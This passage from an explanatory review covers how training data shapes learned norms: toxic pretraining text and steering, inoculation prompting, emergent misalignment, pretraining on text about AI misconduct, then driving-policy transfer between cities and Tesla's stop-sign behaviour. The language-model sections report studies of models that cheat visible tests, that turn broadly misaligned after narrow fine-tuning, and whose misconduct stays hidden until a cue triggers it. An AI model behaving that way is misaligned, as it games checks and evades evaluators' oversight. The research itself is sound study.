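The model whose training text included 4chan was more toxic than the model trained without it before any correction, but less toxic after every correction in the table. The difference was large for steering, in which the researchers find a direction in the network's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text and push the activity away from the toxic end as the model generates text.

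Li and colleagues explain this by how cleanly a network represents a concept. A network has to fit more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If *v*ᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, scaled to length one, they define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

If the direction for toxicity overlaps with, for example, the direction for talking about religion, suppressing one damages the other. In a toy network that had to represent twelve patterns in four dimensions, rare patterns overlapped less with the others as the researchers made them more common in training. In the larger models, simple classifiers applied to the internal activity recognised toxic text more accurately if the training text had included 4chan.

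Steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. The strongest setting brought the 4chan model's Toxigen score down to 2.6, but its prediction loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, a larger rise than the clean model's under the same steering. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model under weak steering and the clean model under medium steering. The 4chan model had lower toxicity on Toxigen (16.3 against 28.3), about the same on Real Toxicity Prompts (20.1 against 20.4) and a lower loss (2.65 against 2.72). Its advantage is therefore real, but smaller than the 2.6 score suggests.

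Steering became less effective again when 4chan exceeded about 10 percent of the training text. The best share probably depends on the model and the corpus, and C4 is an unusual starting point because it already excludes most offensive pages. Someone auditing a corpus can't predict from its share of toxic text whether that text will make the finished model better or worse. The effect depends on whether the developer corrects the model before release, since the toxic text makes an uncorrected model worse.

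### Training on what filters discard

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether filtering is necessary. They drew a random pool of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1 and 50.4 percent of it. The strictest followed DataComp-LM's recipe. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters and compared how well each predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic textbooks.

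The smallest models did worst with the unfiltered pool. Models with 330 million parameters or more, if trained long enough, did better with the unfiltered pool than with any of the five filtered versions. The test text was polished and partly educational, so also training on the text that the filters removed made large models better at predicting the kind of prose that curators prefer.

Larger pools need more computation before the filter stops helping. For a model with a billion parameters, the filter stopped helping after about one pass through the 670-million-token pool, about three passes through a pool of 2 billion tokens and about ten through a pool of 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extend this trend to the 240 trillion tokens of DataComp-LM's full crawl and estimate that training without a filter would work better at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is 2,000 times the figure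 they cite for the largest current training runs, so curators still have a practical reason to filter.

Large models also tolerated outright junk. The researchers added web documents with their words in random order, in some runs eight times as much as the original pool. Models with 330 million parameters still benefited from most of these mixtures. The suggested explanation is that a large network can handle different kinds of text separately. Mohri and colleagues prove a version of this for a very simple model that has to learn several tasks whose inputs don't overlap. If the model has room for *r* components and the tasks together contain ρ of them, with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, the lowest error it can reach is

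$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho} \sigma_j^2 + \text{noise}$$

The sum is zero and the tasks don't interfere with each other if the model has enough capacity. Otherwise, the model loses the weakest components first.

The condition about inputs matters most for norms, because a model can keep two norms apart only if something in the text indicates which one applies. The experiment with scrambled documents shows this directly. Models that had read scrambled text lost their advantage at the first token of a document, where nothing yet indicates whether the words will be in order. The researchers also expect real harm from text that gives conflicting answers to the same question, such as many pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France, but they found few factual contradictions in Common Crawl. People do disagree about manners and politics, however, and a model without a cue has to fall back on the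 more common view or the view found on the kind of page that the prompt most resembles.

The study supports keeping more people's writing in a corpus, but it measured prediction and benchmark scores, not whose habits a model adopts by default. It also included no post-training.

### Same examples, different instructions

If a model learns which behaviour belongs to which situation, changing the stated situation should change what it learns from the same demonstrations. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further training on maths questions answered entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated questions in capitalised Spanish. In another run, they used the same answers but began each example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the instruction after training,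 the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

The instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability *p* of 0.001 when nothing calls for Spanish and 0.9 when the instruction does. Training adjusts the score *z* that the network assigns to the answer, and for a single choice the slope of the logarithmic loss is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1 - p)$$

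The push towards Spanish is 0.999 without the instruction and 0.1 with it. Because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training puts little pressure on the model to change what it does in general.

Several results fit this explanation. Irrelevant instructions did not work as inoculations, and neither did one that closely resembled an effective instruction but left out the unwanted trait. In another test, the researchers taught a small model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. An instruction that relied on this association worked only after the model had learned it.

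In a separate study also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to faults that developers encounter in practice. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programs that cheat by producing the one answer that a visible test checks for. When the training examples explicitly asked for such programs, the model cheated less on ordinary requests, and with two of the four wordings it wrote correct programs more often than before training. The method also reduced flattery and abusive replies, but it is sensitive to wording. In the flattery experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

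The instructions are therefore part of the demonstration environment even when they don't change any recorded action. ACME's operators were given only three phrases to say, and that restriction shaped what they did. Here the answers stay the same, but the stated reason for them shapes what the model learns. The casual, neutral and rushed labels on the George Mason helmet recordings could similarly shape what a robot learns.

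### When narrow examples change conduct broadly

Most of these experiments changed roughly the behaviour that the text demonstrated, but in 2025 Betley and others found a case in which the change spread much further. They trained language models on programming answers that contained security flaws and no warning about them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

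One interpretation is that the model infers what kind of assistant would write such answers, and then acts like that assistant everywhere. The examples don't have to be harmful, so a curator who checks each document for harmful content can miss them. Tan and colleagues produced the same effect with answers that expressed odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not with answers that expressed popular ones. Telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the spread from both the harmful examples and the odd tastes.

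General questions can also fail to reveal the effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20 percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When asked what to do about boredom on a fishing trip, it gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time, compared with zero for the same question about a road trip. The model had learned from the training data that fish recipes are poisoned, and had extended this rule from cooking to other topics connected with the sea.

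Mixing insecure programs with ordinary helpful conversations gave a similar result. With 20 percent insecure programs, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of general questions. The rate rose to 22.3 percent when the researchers asked for the answers to be formatted as code. After inoculation, the misconduct could also return when a prompt included the instruction used in training. Harmless instructions of similar form could have the same effect, even some with the opposite meaning. The misconduct returned less often when the model had written its own training answers or when the examples included written reasoning.

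A large corpus contains many small groups of documents with their own customs. These results suggest that a model can learn such a custom without showing it in ordinary tests, then follow it when a prompt resembles the documents it came from. The ability to tell sources apart, which lets a large model benefit from low-quality text, can also keep bad habits from appearing in those tests.

### Does post-training erase what pretraining taught?

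A developer might reply that hardly anyone uses a model straight after pretraining. If post-training overwrites the norms a model learned from its pretraining corpus, the choice of corpus affects the model's knowledge and skill but not its conduct.

Tice and colleagues tested this by giving all their models the same post-training, adapted from Olmo 3's, with 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. Both sets included safety examples. After post-training, the team told the models either that they were an AI assistant or that they were a helpful, honest and harmless one. The next table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's rate of misaligned choices and that of the model trained on unaltered text. A negative number means fewer misaligned choices.

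| Text about AI in the corpus | Before post-training | After, "AI" | After, "helpful, honest and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly removed | −13.8 | −9.6 | −5.8 |
| Good conduct throughout | −35.5 | −28.6 | −24.2 |
| Good conduct at the end | −43.8 | −26.6 | −24.1 |
| Misconduct throughout | +6.1 | −14.2 | −12.6 |
| Misconduct at the end | +28.8 | +6.5 | +9.1 |

After post-training, models trained on text about good conduct throughout pretraining kept between two thirds and four fifths of their advantage. Post-training reduced the effect of text about misconduct added late in pretraining by more than two thirds but did not remove it. These figures are evidence that post-training does not fully erase the effects of pretraining text.

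The model trained on text about misconduct throughout was the exception. Before post-training, it behaved slightly worse than the model trained on unaltered text, but afterward it behaved clearly better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the misconduct easier for post-training to target, which is similar to what the 4chan experiment found for toxicity. If that is right, a model can keep the ability to distinguish following a norm from violating it, while post-training reverses which of the two it does. But text about misconduct added at the end did not have this benefit, and the researchers have no clear explanation for the difference.

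Other results support the objection. Before post-training, the model that had read about good conduct scored lower for manipulativeness and psychopathy on a personality test, but post-training removed most of these differences. When told it was an AI assistant, the model that had read about good conduct at the end of its training text chose the misaligned action 0.9 percent of the time before post-training and 14.4 percent afterwards. Tice and colleagues attribute this increase to the safety examples used in post-training, which mostly concern users who ask for harmful things, whereas the test concerns AI systems that deceive or seek power.

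The team's figures for other developers' models show that special pretraining text isn't the only way to reach a low rate. OLMo 2 7B, an earlier open model of similar size, chose the misaligned action 7.7 percent of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with good conduct added throughout scored 9.3 percent. The two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to identify a cause, but it suggests that better post-training could have closed much of the gap.

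Further training on unrelated skills did little to change the conduct learned in pretraining. After another 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions, the models' rates were roughly the same as at the end of post-training. But when the team trained them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, all of them became broadly misaligned, and no version of the corpus consistently helped. A model's state before such narrow training may still affect where misalignment appears. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) successfully used a model's internal activity on particular test questions before narrow training to predict how well it would do on them afterward.

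Training on good examples afterwards doesn't reliably repair a model either. Dubiński and colleagues took models that had learned to write insecure programs and trained them on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models then passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues from programming. The misalignment came from earlier post-training rather than pretraining, but the result shows that passing standard tests after corrective training is weak evidence that the training removed any of the misalignment.

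It is uncertain how far these results apply to commercial systems. Tice and colleagues trained each model once, at about $35,000 per model, and tested it by having it choose between two written options. A model that chooses well on this test might still behave differently over a long task with real tools. Ordinary training corpora also don't contain billions of tokens, written to match a test, about well-behaved AI systems, and few would be 10 percent 4chan posts.

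The effects of pretraining text could be stronger or weaker in the larger models that leading companies build. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining's influence grows with model size and the amount of data, and Longpre and colleagues found that the age of the text mattered more in the larger of their two model sizes. But the leading companies also put far more effort into post-training, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which none of these pretraining experiments included.

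## Tests of robots and driving systems outside the places where they learned

Researchers who study robots and cars usually train an agent in one place and test it in another. They can't change one of a city's customs and record the city again, as they could edit a language model's corpus and retrain the model.

### A wheelchair that learned to keep right

Robots can learn local habits. *Socially-Aware Navigation Using Topological Maps and Social Norm Learning* (Johnson and Kuipers, 2018) describes a robot wheelchair at the University of Michigan that observed pedestrians, treated consistent biases in their movements as social norms, and used those norms to plan its own path. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues, 2021) reports that the wheelchair learned to keep right. Other teams had written the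 same norm by hand, as a term in a reward function or a constraint on the planner.

The wheelchair's map reduced its surroundings to places and the paths between them, so it could learn from a practical number of observations. This simplification also helps a learned habit carry over to new places. If the wheelchair has learned that people keep right in corridors, it would apply that rule in any corridor, including one in Singapore.

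A vehicle that copies pedestrians accurately may still behave in the wrong way for a vehicle. Golchoubian and colleagues showed 116 people in the United States and Canada sketches of a self-driving golf cart in an airport or shopping mall. For a corridor where everyone walks in the same direction, participants who imagined themselves as pedestrians preferred the cart on the left, mainly because they thought faster traffic belongs there. Those who imagined themselves as passengers had no clear preference. A cart that had learned to keep right from the pedestrians around it would be on the side that pedestrians liked less.

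### From Boston to Singapore

The nuPlan dataset makes transfer tests for cars fairly easy because one company recorded the data in all four cities. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) cloned one policy from 3,200 nine-second scenes in Boston and another from the same number in Singapore. They ran both in a simulator on 800 new scenes from each city. The policies receive the car's speed and goal, nearby vehicles, and the lanes and road edges, but no camera images, so unfamiliar buildings or camera lenses can't explain a failure. The table shows how often the cars reached their goals in time.

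| Policy learned in | Success in Boston | Success in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.8% | 42.3% |
| Singapore | 36.7% | 55.5% |

The Boston policy's 42 percent in Singapore looks less dramatic beside its 56 percent at home. One city may also be harder than the other, and one policy may simply be better. Comparing both policies in both cities removes these two effects, if they simply add up. If *m*(*X*, *Y*) is the success rate of a policy from city *X* in city *Y*, with B for Boston and S for Singapore, the average advantage of driving at home is

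$$\frac{m(B,B) + m(S,S) - m(B,S) - m(S,B)}{2} = 16.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

Driving side, the most obvious possible cause, accounts for about a tenth of this home advantage. Wang and colleagues flipped the maps left to right, so that traffic in Singapore kept right while the lanes and junctions were otherwise the same. The Boston policy's success rate in mirrored Singapore rose only to 44.0 percent, and the Singapore policy's rate in mirrored Boston rose to 38.2 percent. With these rates, the home advantage is still 14.6 points.

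The remainder combines road layout, lane width, traffic density and unwritten habits. The Boston policy left the road in 36.0 percent of its Singapore runs and had a collision in only 3.9 percent, which suggests that layout matters a great deal. In one scene, the cars drifted off a road narrower than those they had learned on. But a habit learned elsewhere can also make a car leave the road. In a Boston scene, a car with the Singapore policy drifted left into the oncoming lane, hit another car head-on and then left the road.

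The test may understate the problems a foreign habit causes, because the same policy controlled every moving car. In Singapore, the Boston policy shared the road with copies of itself rather than with Singaporean drivers.

### Practising on the local map

Developers usually adapt a car by recording more human driving in the new city. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a method called NOMAD, which needs only the city's map and basic information such as speed limits and traffic density. It places cars at plausible starting points in a simulator, gives them goals, and has copies of the Boston policy drive among one another. This is known as self-play. Each car's reward is

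$$r = 1.0 \cdot [\text{reached goal}] - 0.75 \cdot [\text{collided}] - 0.75 \cdot [\text{left the road}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. A car trained only on this reward could reach its goals while driving in ways no person would. NOMAD therefore starts from the cloned Boston policy π⁰ and penalises the adapted policy π_θ for moving away from it:

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{reward}}(\theta) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)\big], \qquad \lambda = 0.08$$

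The divergence D_KL is large when the adapted policy rarely takes actions that the Boston policy often takes. The next table compares the results in Singapore. Realism, scored from 0 to 1, measures how likely the policy would be to produce the recorded human driving.

| Policy | Success in Singapore | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned in Boston | 42.3% | 0.680 |
| Cloned in Singapore | 55.5% | 0.701 |
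| Self-play in Singapore from scratch | about 99% | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| NOMAD | 87.3% to 94.3% | 0.757 to 0.770 |
| Recorded human driving | 100% | 0.858 |

The ranges for NOMAD cover versions saved at different points in training. A version that succeeds more than 90 percent of the time has a realism score of about 0.765. The local map matters a lot, because the same amount of self-play in Boston produced a much smaller improvement in Singapore. Adding 3,200 recordings of Singaporean drivers to the self-play training helped only modestly.

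NOMAD's cars learned Singapore's roads from a map, but there is little sign that they learned local driving norms. The component of the realism score for staying on the road rose from about 0.55 to more than 0.87. The component for interactions with other vehicles hardly changed, and the one for speed and acceleration fell from about 0.51 to 0.42.

The penalty even protects some of Boston's habits. Consider a single choice between two actions. The Boston policy takes the first with probability *p*, the adapted policy takes it with probability *q*, and in the new city it earns Δ less than the second. The best *q* then satisfies

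$$\frac{p - q}{q(1-q)} = \frac{\Delta}{\lambda}$$

Suppose the Boston policy moves right 95 percent of the time, and in Singapore moving right turns a completed trip into a collision. Then Δ is 1.75, and *q* falls to about 4 percent. If moving right only annoys other drivers, Δ is zero, and *q* stays at 95 percent. The reward therefore corrects only habits that cause crashes or keep the car from reaching its goal, and the penalty preserves the rest.

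Two further tests fit this account. Cars from five separate NOMAD training runs drove together as well as cars from the same run, which Wang and colleagues attribute to all the runs starting from the same policy. When the other cars followed recorded human paths, success rates fell, though NOMAD still did far better than the unadapted Boston policy. The researchers suggest that the rates fell because NOMAD's cars drove as if others would give way in return. However, cars on recorded paths can't react to anyone, so even a Singaporean driver couldn't rely on them to give way. The researchers acknowledge that a map alone doesn't capture local driving culture.

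### Planners in the same four cities

A planner's predictions can improve in a new city while its driving gets worse. In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) tested a diffusion planner, which generates a path by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. They trained the planner further on three of nuPlan's four cities and tested it on all four. They measured how far each planned path strayed sideways from the line of the car's starting lane within eight seconds. The table gives the averages in metres.

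| Test city | Before extra training | City left out of extra training | City included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.17 | 1.63 | 1.71 |
| Pittsburgh | 4.51 | 3.40 | 3.15 to 3.49 |
| Las Vegas | 1.86 | 1.34 | 1.25 to 1.42 |
| Singapore | 8.64 | 5.60 | 5.10 to 5.61 |

The extra training reduced the sideways distance everywhere, and by almost the same amount whether or not it included the test city. The improvement therefore probably has little to do with local habits. Although the extra training left Singapore out, the planner had probably already seen the city, because it originally learned from nuPlan.

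The extra training made the planner drive worse in a closed-loop simulator. With Singapore left out, the planner's score in that city fell from 0.858 to 0.598. Scores also fell in the other three cities, and three of the four declines were statistically significant. A small sideways distance is not in itself good driving, because a car turning a corner should move a long way sideways. In related tests, Li and colleagues found that two other methods achieved small distances by planning paths that hardly moved forward or hardly depended on the scene.

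Their main experiments, on maps of seven smaller areas, show how much road layout can matter by itself. Extra training on 20 scenes from one new area reduced the average sideways distance across three new areas from 12.4 to 6.9 metres. These scenes contained no other road users, so local driving manners could not have affected the result. The version trained nearest to a new place may not be the best one to use there. In a dense urban area close to the University of Tokyo's Hongo campus, the version trained on that campus did worst of the four available.

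*Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Vasudevan, Peri et al., 2024) presents AdaptiveDriver, a planner that appears to transfer almost perfectly to new cities. It chooses its path by hand-written rules and uses what it learns from recordings to predict how other drivers will behave. The researchers described each city's drivers by finding the settings of a simple car-following model that best reproduced the recordings. The next table shows two of these settings, followed by closed-loop scores out of 100 with and without the test city in training.

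| City | Minimum gap (m) | Time behind the car ahead (s) | Score, city included | Score, city left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.0 | 0.5 | 92.42 | 92.02 |
| Boston | 1.0 | 1.5 | 96.44 | 96.23 |
| Singapore | 2.5 | 1.5 | 95.20 | 95.12 |
| Las Vegas | 1.0 | 0.5 | 97.25 | 97.21 |

Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that Boston's drivers follow more closely than Pittsburgh's. The gaps they measured in the recordings were shorter in Boston, but the fitted settings of the car-following model are harder to interpret as driving norms. In the model, a driver's target gap is the minimum gap plus the following time multiplied by the speed. At 10 metres per second, the target gap is 16 metres in Boston and 7 in Pittsburgh. Boston's target gap is smaller only at speeds below one metre per second.

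Leaving a city out of training lowered AdaptiveDriver's score there by at most 0.4 points, partly because driving styles recur from city to city. AdaptiveDriver worked best when it sorted traffic into 16 styles based on the previous two seconds, instead of using one style per city. But the simulator makes the test easier than a real move to a new city would be. Its other cars follow recorded routes, and one fixed version of the car-following model sets their speeds in every city. Simulated drivers in Pittsburgh therefore react exactly like those in Las Vegas, so a planner can't lose points for surprising drivers who are used to local habits.

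### Telling the policy where it is

A builder with recordings from many cities can keep their driving customs separate by giving the policy a label for the current city. *Learning to Drive Anywhere* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) does this with AnyD, a single policy for Singapore and ten American cities. Its other inputs are a front-camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. Training turns each city label into a list of numbers that strengthens or weakens different visual features, so the same image can lead to different driving in different cities.

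The policy predicts where a human driver would go over the next 2.5 seconds. Its average error was 1.16 metres without the label, 1.09 with it, and 1.05 with the label and two extra training objectives. One objective trains the network to treat scenes from the same city alike, and the other trains it to distinguish between navigation commands.

The city label does not seem to have helped mainly by teaching the policy which side to drive on. Singapore is the only one of the eleven cities with traffic on the left, but the full method reduced its error only from 1.10 to 1.03 metres, while the error in Austin fell from 1.38 to 1.16. A car already in the left lane probably needs no label to stay there for two and a half seconds. The label may also help for reasons unrelated to customs, because the recordings come from three datasets made by different companies with different equipment, so a city's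 name also gives the policy information about the camera.

Zhu and colleagues then ran a closed-loop test in simulated towns with different driving behaviour, including traffic on the left. AnyD's driving score was 0.50 out of 1, compared with 0.36 for an earlier planner without location information. The earlier planner also had a different network design, so the difference in scores can't be attributed entirely to location information.

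AnyD had recordings from every city where the researchers tested it on real data. Its city label keeps it from applying Pittsburgh's driving habits in Singapore, but a twelfth city would have no label. The builder would have to record new demonstrations there or choose an existing label and accept the habits of the city it represents.

### Robots in unfamiliar crowds

Tests of robots are less conclusive. Marpally and colleagues ran two general-purpose navigation models, ViNT and NoMaD, on recordings from three datasets. (NoMaD is unrelated to the driving method NOMAD.) Both models predict a path from camera images and had learned partly from SCAND, the Austin recordings. The table shows the average distance in metres between the end of the predicted path and the place the demonstrator reached.

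| Model | SCAND, used in training | ACME, five countries | MuSoHu, recorded in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViNT | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| NoMaD | 0.79 | 1.44 | 1.53 |

Each model's error was nearly twice as large on ACME as on SCAND. Foreign customs are a tempting explanation, but the errors were about as large on MuSoHu, which is as American as SCAND. Familiarity with SCAND and differences in camera height could explain the whole pattern. (The two models can't be compared with each other, because NoMaD predicts eight points ahead and ViNT only five.)

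Crowding also affects performance. Marpally and colleagues tested a conventional planner that had not been trained on recordings from any country. It failed about twice as often per minute on ACME as on SCAND, mainly because people were standing where it was supposed to go. But when it did find a path, the path differed from the operator's by a similar amount in all three datasets. Crowding therefore explains the planner's failures better than it explains the learned models' larger errors.

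Models that predict pedestrians' movements have the same problem. Marpally and colleagues trained five of them on two older, much smaller collections of mostly outdoor recordings. The models' average errors were 0.21 to 0.34 metres on those collections and 0.54 to 0.75 metres for moving pedestrians in ACME. Neither set of results is broken down by country, so a model that did well in Michigan and badly in Singapore would look the same as one that did moderately badly in both.

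None of these studies trained a social navigation policy in one country and then ran it among pedestrians in another. ACME's recordings are a reasonable starting point for such a test, because the teams in Bonn and Singapore used small four-legged robots of the same make, and people keep right in Bonn and left in Singapore. Researchers could train one policy on each site's recordings, run both policies at both sites, and calculate the home advantage as for Boston and Singapore. They would need to match the crowds and mask people in the same way. They should also record which side the robot passes on, because a robot can reach its goal after forcing everyone to step aside.

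### Whether enough data removes the problem

A developer with a large fleet might reply that small datasets caused most of these failures. Wang and colleagues' Boston policy learned from eight hours of recordings and failed 44 percent of the time even in Boston. A system trained on hundreds of cities would have encountered many more road layouts and driving styles, and it might infer local practice from the traffic around it. AdaptiveDriver could recognise driving styles in a city it had not learned from, which gives this reply some support.

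Wayve, a British self-driving company, published an account of a 500-city tour in 2025. According to Wang and colleagues, Wayve's large models can drive without local training data in cities similar enough to the ones they learned from, but still need new demonstrations for cities with distinctly different traffic patterns. Scale thus seems to reduce the number of places that need their own recordings, but not to zero.

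It is also hard to judge in advance whether two places are close enough for a car trained in one to drive well in the other. Boston and Pittsburgh are in the same country, and people drive on the same side of the road in both, but a car trained without examples of the Pittsburgh left may treat an oncoming driver's early turn as a mistake. A successful trip doesn't show that a car has adopted local customs either. The car may have followed the most common custom in its training data while other drivers adjusted, and counts of crashes and completed trips would not reveal this.

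More data from the same places also helps a policy copy drivers there. When Zhu and colleagues added YouTube driving videos from AnyD's eleven cities, its average error fell from 1.05 to 0.97 metres. Cities with few recordings benefited most clearly, such as Mountain View, where the error fell from 1.40 to 1.23 metres. But the videos contained no information about driving customs in other cities, such as Jakarta.

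The strongest version of the scale argument would need a network that infers the local norm from its surroundings, as a visitor might after noticing that everyone walks on the left. Varied training data makes this possible, because no single side is right everywhere. It works only if the cues are visible before the car or robot has to act, and an empty corridor has no cues about which side the next person will take.

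### Choosing a style at deployment

A robot can learn several styles instead of inheriting one, and its operator can choose among them. In *SoGuDiff*, Schaible, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a diffusion planner with four settings, each running from −1 to 1. The settings control how much distance the robot keeps, which side it passes on, how readily it yields and how carefully it avoids walking between people in a group.

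Its demonstrations come from a second planner and not from people. That planner generated many possible paths for each scene and kept those with the lowest cost, using a formula that included the chosen style. Each demonstration varied only one setting. When the trained robot plans a path, it estimates the noise to remove at each step as

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(\text{scene}) + \sum_i w_i \big[\epsilon(\text{scene}, s_i) - \epsilon(\text{scene})\big]$$

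where ε(scene) is the estimate without any style, *sᵢ* is the chosen value of setting *i*, and *wᵢ* is the strength of its influence. The term in brackets is the change that the style makes to the estimate, so the robot can combine styles that it never saw together.

The passing-side setting worked well in 500 simulated encounters. On a scale from 1 (always following the keep-right convention) to −1 (always following the keep-left one), the robot averaged +0.763 at one extreme, +0.071 at neutral and −0.705 at the other extreme. Settings halfway between neutral and each extreme gave +0.744 and −0.681, so the robot's preference was nearly as strong there as at the extremes.

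The robot also exaggerated the behavior in its demonstrations. At the keep-left extreme, the planner that produced the demonstrations averaged only −0.567 when it controlled the robot directly. The robot overshot because its total style weight was 5, which pushes the path further in the requested direction than the demonstrations went. A builder who uses this method with recordings of people could therefore deploy a robot that follows a custom more strongly than the people do.

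Settings can affect norms the operator didn't mean to change. The passing-side average moved to +0.232 at the maximum distance setting and to −0.148 at the minimum. When Schaible and colleagues set all four controls to their maximum, the preference for the right weakened from +0.763 to +0.405. When they set distance low and care around groups high, the robot still spent 17.2 percent of its time between people walking together, barely less than the 18.0 percent with neutral settings.

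The simulated pedestrians reacted to one another but ignored the robot, so the test doesn't show what happens when a person and a robot both try to adjust to each other. The researchers reproduced left-side and right-side passing on a real wheeled robot, but only in demonstrations.

People can dispute an explicit setting just as they can dispute a hand-written rule, but the designers still decide which norms get a setting and how to measure them. SoGuDiff defines distance using zones of about 0.5, 1.2 and 3.7 metres, which the anthropologist Edward Hall published in 1966. It uses the same zones wherever the robot is. An operator in Singapore would know to choose the left side but would need local measurements to choose a distance.

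Traffic law can supply some of the values for cars. Wang and colleagues describe LLaDA, a system in which a language model reads the local traffic code and corrects a car's plan when the plan breaks a rule. This could stop a car from turning right on red in New York, where the law forbids it. It would not help with the Pittsburgh left, because that custom contradicts the written code.

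## How deployed cars and released language models behave

Outsiders can rarely tell which stage of training gave a released car or chatbot an odd habit. Tesla's engineers have explained most of how one such habit arose in the company's cars.

### Stop signs

In August 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, livestreamed a drive around Palo Alto, California, in a car with version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's driver-assistance software. Musk said that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of code and that version 12 had almost none of them (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*). Version 12 had learned from videos of people driving Teslas, and it had no line of code for stopping at a stop sign or leaving room for cyclists.

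At one intersection the car slowed, crossed the stop line and drove on without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5 percent of people stop at stop signs, citing data Tesla had analysed. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

Companies rarely describe both a habit of their demonstrators and their decision to override it, as Tesla did, but its two remarks were brief. The 0.5 percent figure depends on how long a car must stand still to count as stopped, and "artificially trained" could mean several things. Tesla may have recorded new full stops, or it may have given extra weight to the few it had. Each of those few would then have had to count hundreds or thousands of times.

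Two years later, the cars stopped much more reliably. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, includes tests on fixed routes in six European cities between June and November 2025. A car failed a test if the safety driver had to take over to keep it safe or legal. At stop signs, the cars passed 2,516 of 2,707 tests, or 92.9 percent. Only one of the 24 kinds of situation tested, keeping out of bus lanes, had a lower pass rate. At crosswalks, the cars passed 99.7 percent of tests. Imitation may not explain every failure at stop signs, since a car can also overlook a sign. But a car trained to imitate people is likely to need the most correction where those people rarely followed the rule.

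### Choosing the drivers

Musk also said during the 2023 drive that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving, so somebody at Tesla has to decide whose driving is good. In 2024 Business Insider reported that the company's annotators, who label video clips, had prioritised footage from Musk and selected drivers. This concerns labelling more than demonstration. Labels teach the software to recognise lanes, signs and other vehicles, so extra labels from Musk's usual routes could make every Tesla more capable on those roads. His driving style would spread only if the same clips were also used as examples of how to drive.

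For Europe, Tesla collected what it calls "Golden Manual" data from trained operators driving by hand. They covered 1.95 million miles, including about 202,000 in Germany, 160,000 in France and 183,000 in the United Kingdom, where people drive on the left. Operators who know that a car will learn from them probably stop at more stop signs than ordinary owners do. If so, the European recordings contain a stricter norm than the videos Elluswamy described, but the mileage doesn't show how much those recordings influenced the finished system.

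### An exemption for learned driving

European regulators must approve a driver-assistance system before people can use it on the road. United Nations Regulation R171 limits what such systems may do, and Article 39 of the EU's approval law allows exceptions for new technology. According to Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), the applicant must show that the new technology is at least as safe as the existing rules require.

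Tesla based part of its case on how FSD learns. In its application, it described a neural network whose behaviours "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans", and called the result incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". Tesla asked for five exemptions. Two, one for highways and one for other roads, would let the car start manoeuvres such as lane changes without prompting drivers to put their hands on the wheel. A third would let it start them even after a warning that the driver is distracted. A fourth would allow sharper sideways acceleration. The fifth would let the car exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to match surrounding traffic.

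Tesla's appeal to imitation is weaker than it looks, because a regulator can check whether a car stopped at a line or stayed below 50 kilometres an hour without knowing how the car chose its path. Tesla's own fixed-route tests checked compliance with traffic law. A network can also be trained to follow a particular rule, as the stop-sign case showed. Tesla has a better argument about rules that prescribe how a system must work internally. Traficom accepts that some current requirements assume a car with separate functions and do not fully fit a single network that does everything.

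To support the request about speed, Tesla drew 708 random samples from its European test fleet. In each sample, the car was exceeding the speed limit it had detected, a function called "vision max speed" had raised its permitted maximum, and at least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction. After removing slow traffic, Tesla compared the car's speed with its neighbours' speeds in the remaining 680 samples. The car was at or below their median speed in 668 of them (98 percent). In the other 12, it slightly exceeded the median but never the speed of the fastest neighbour.

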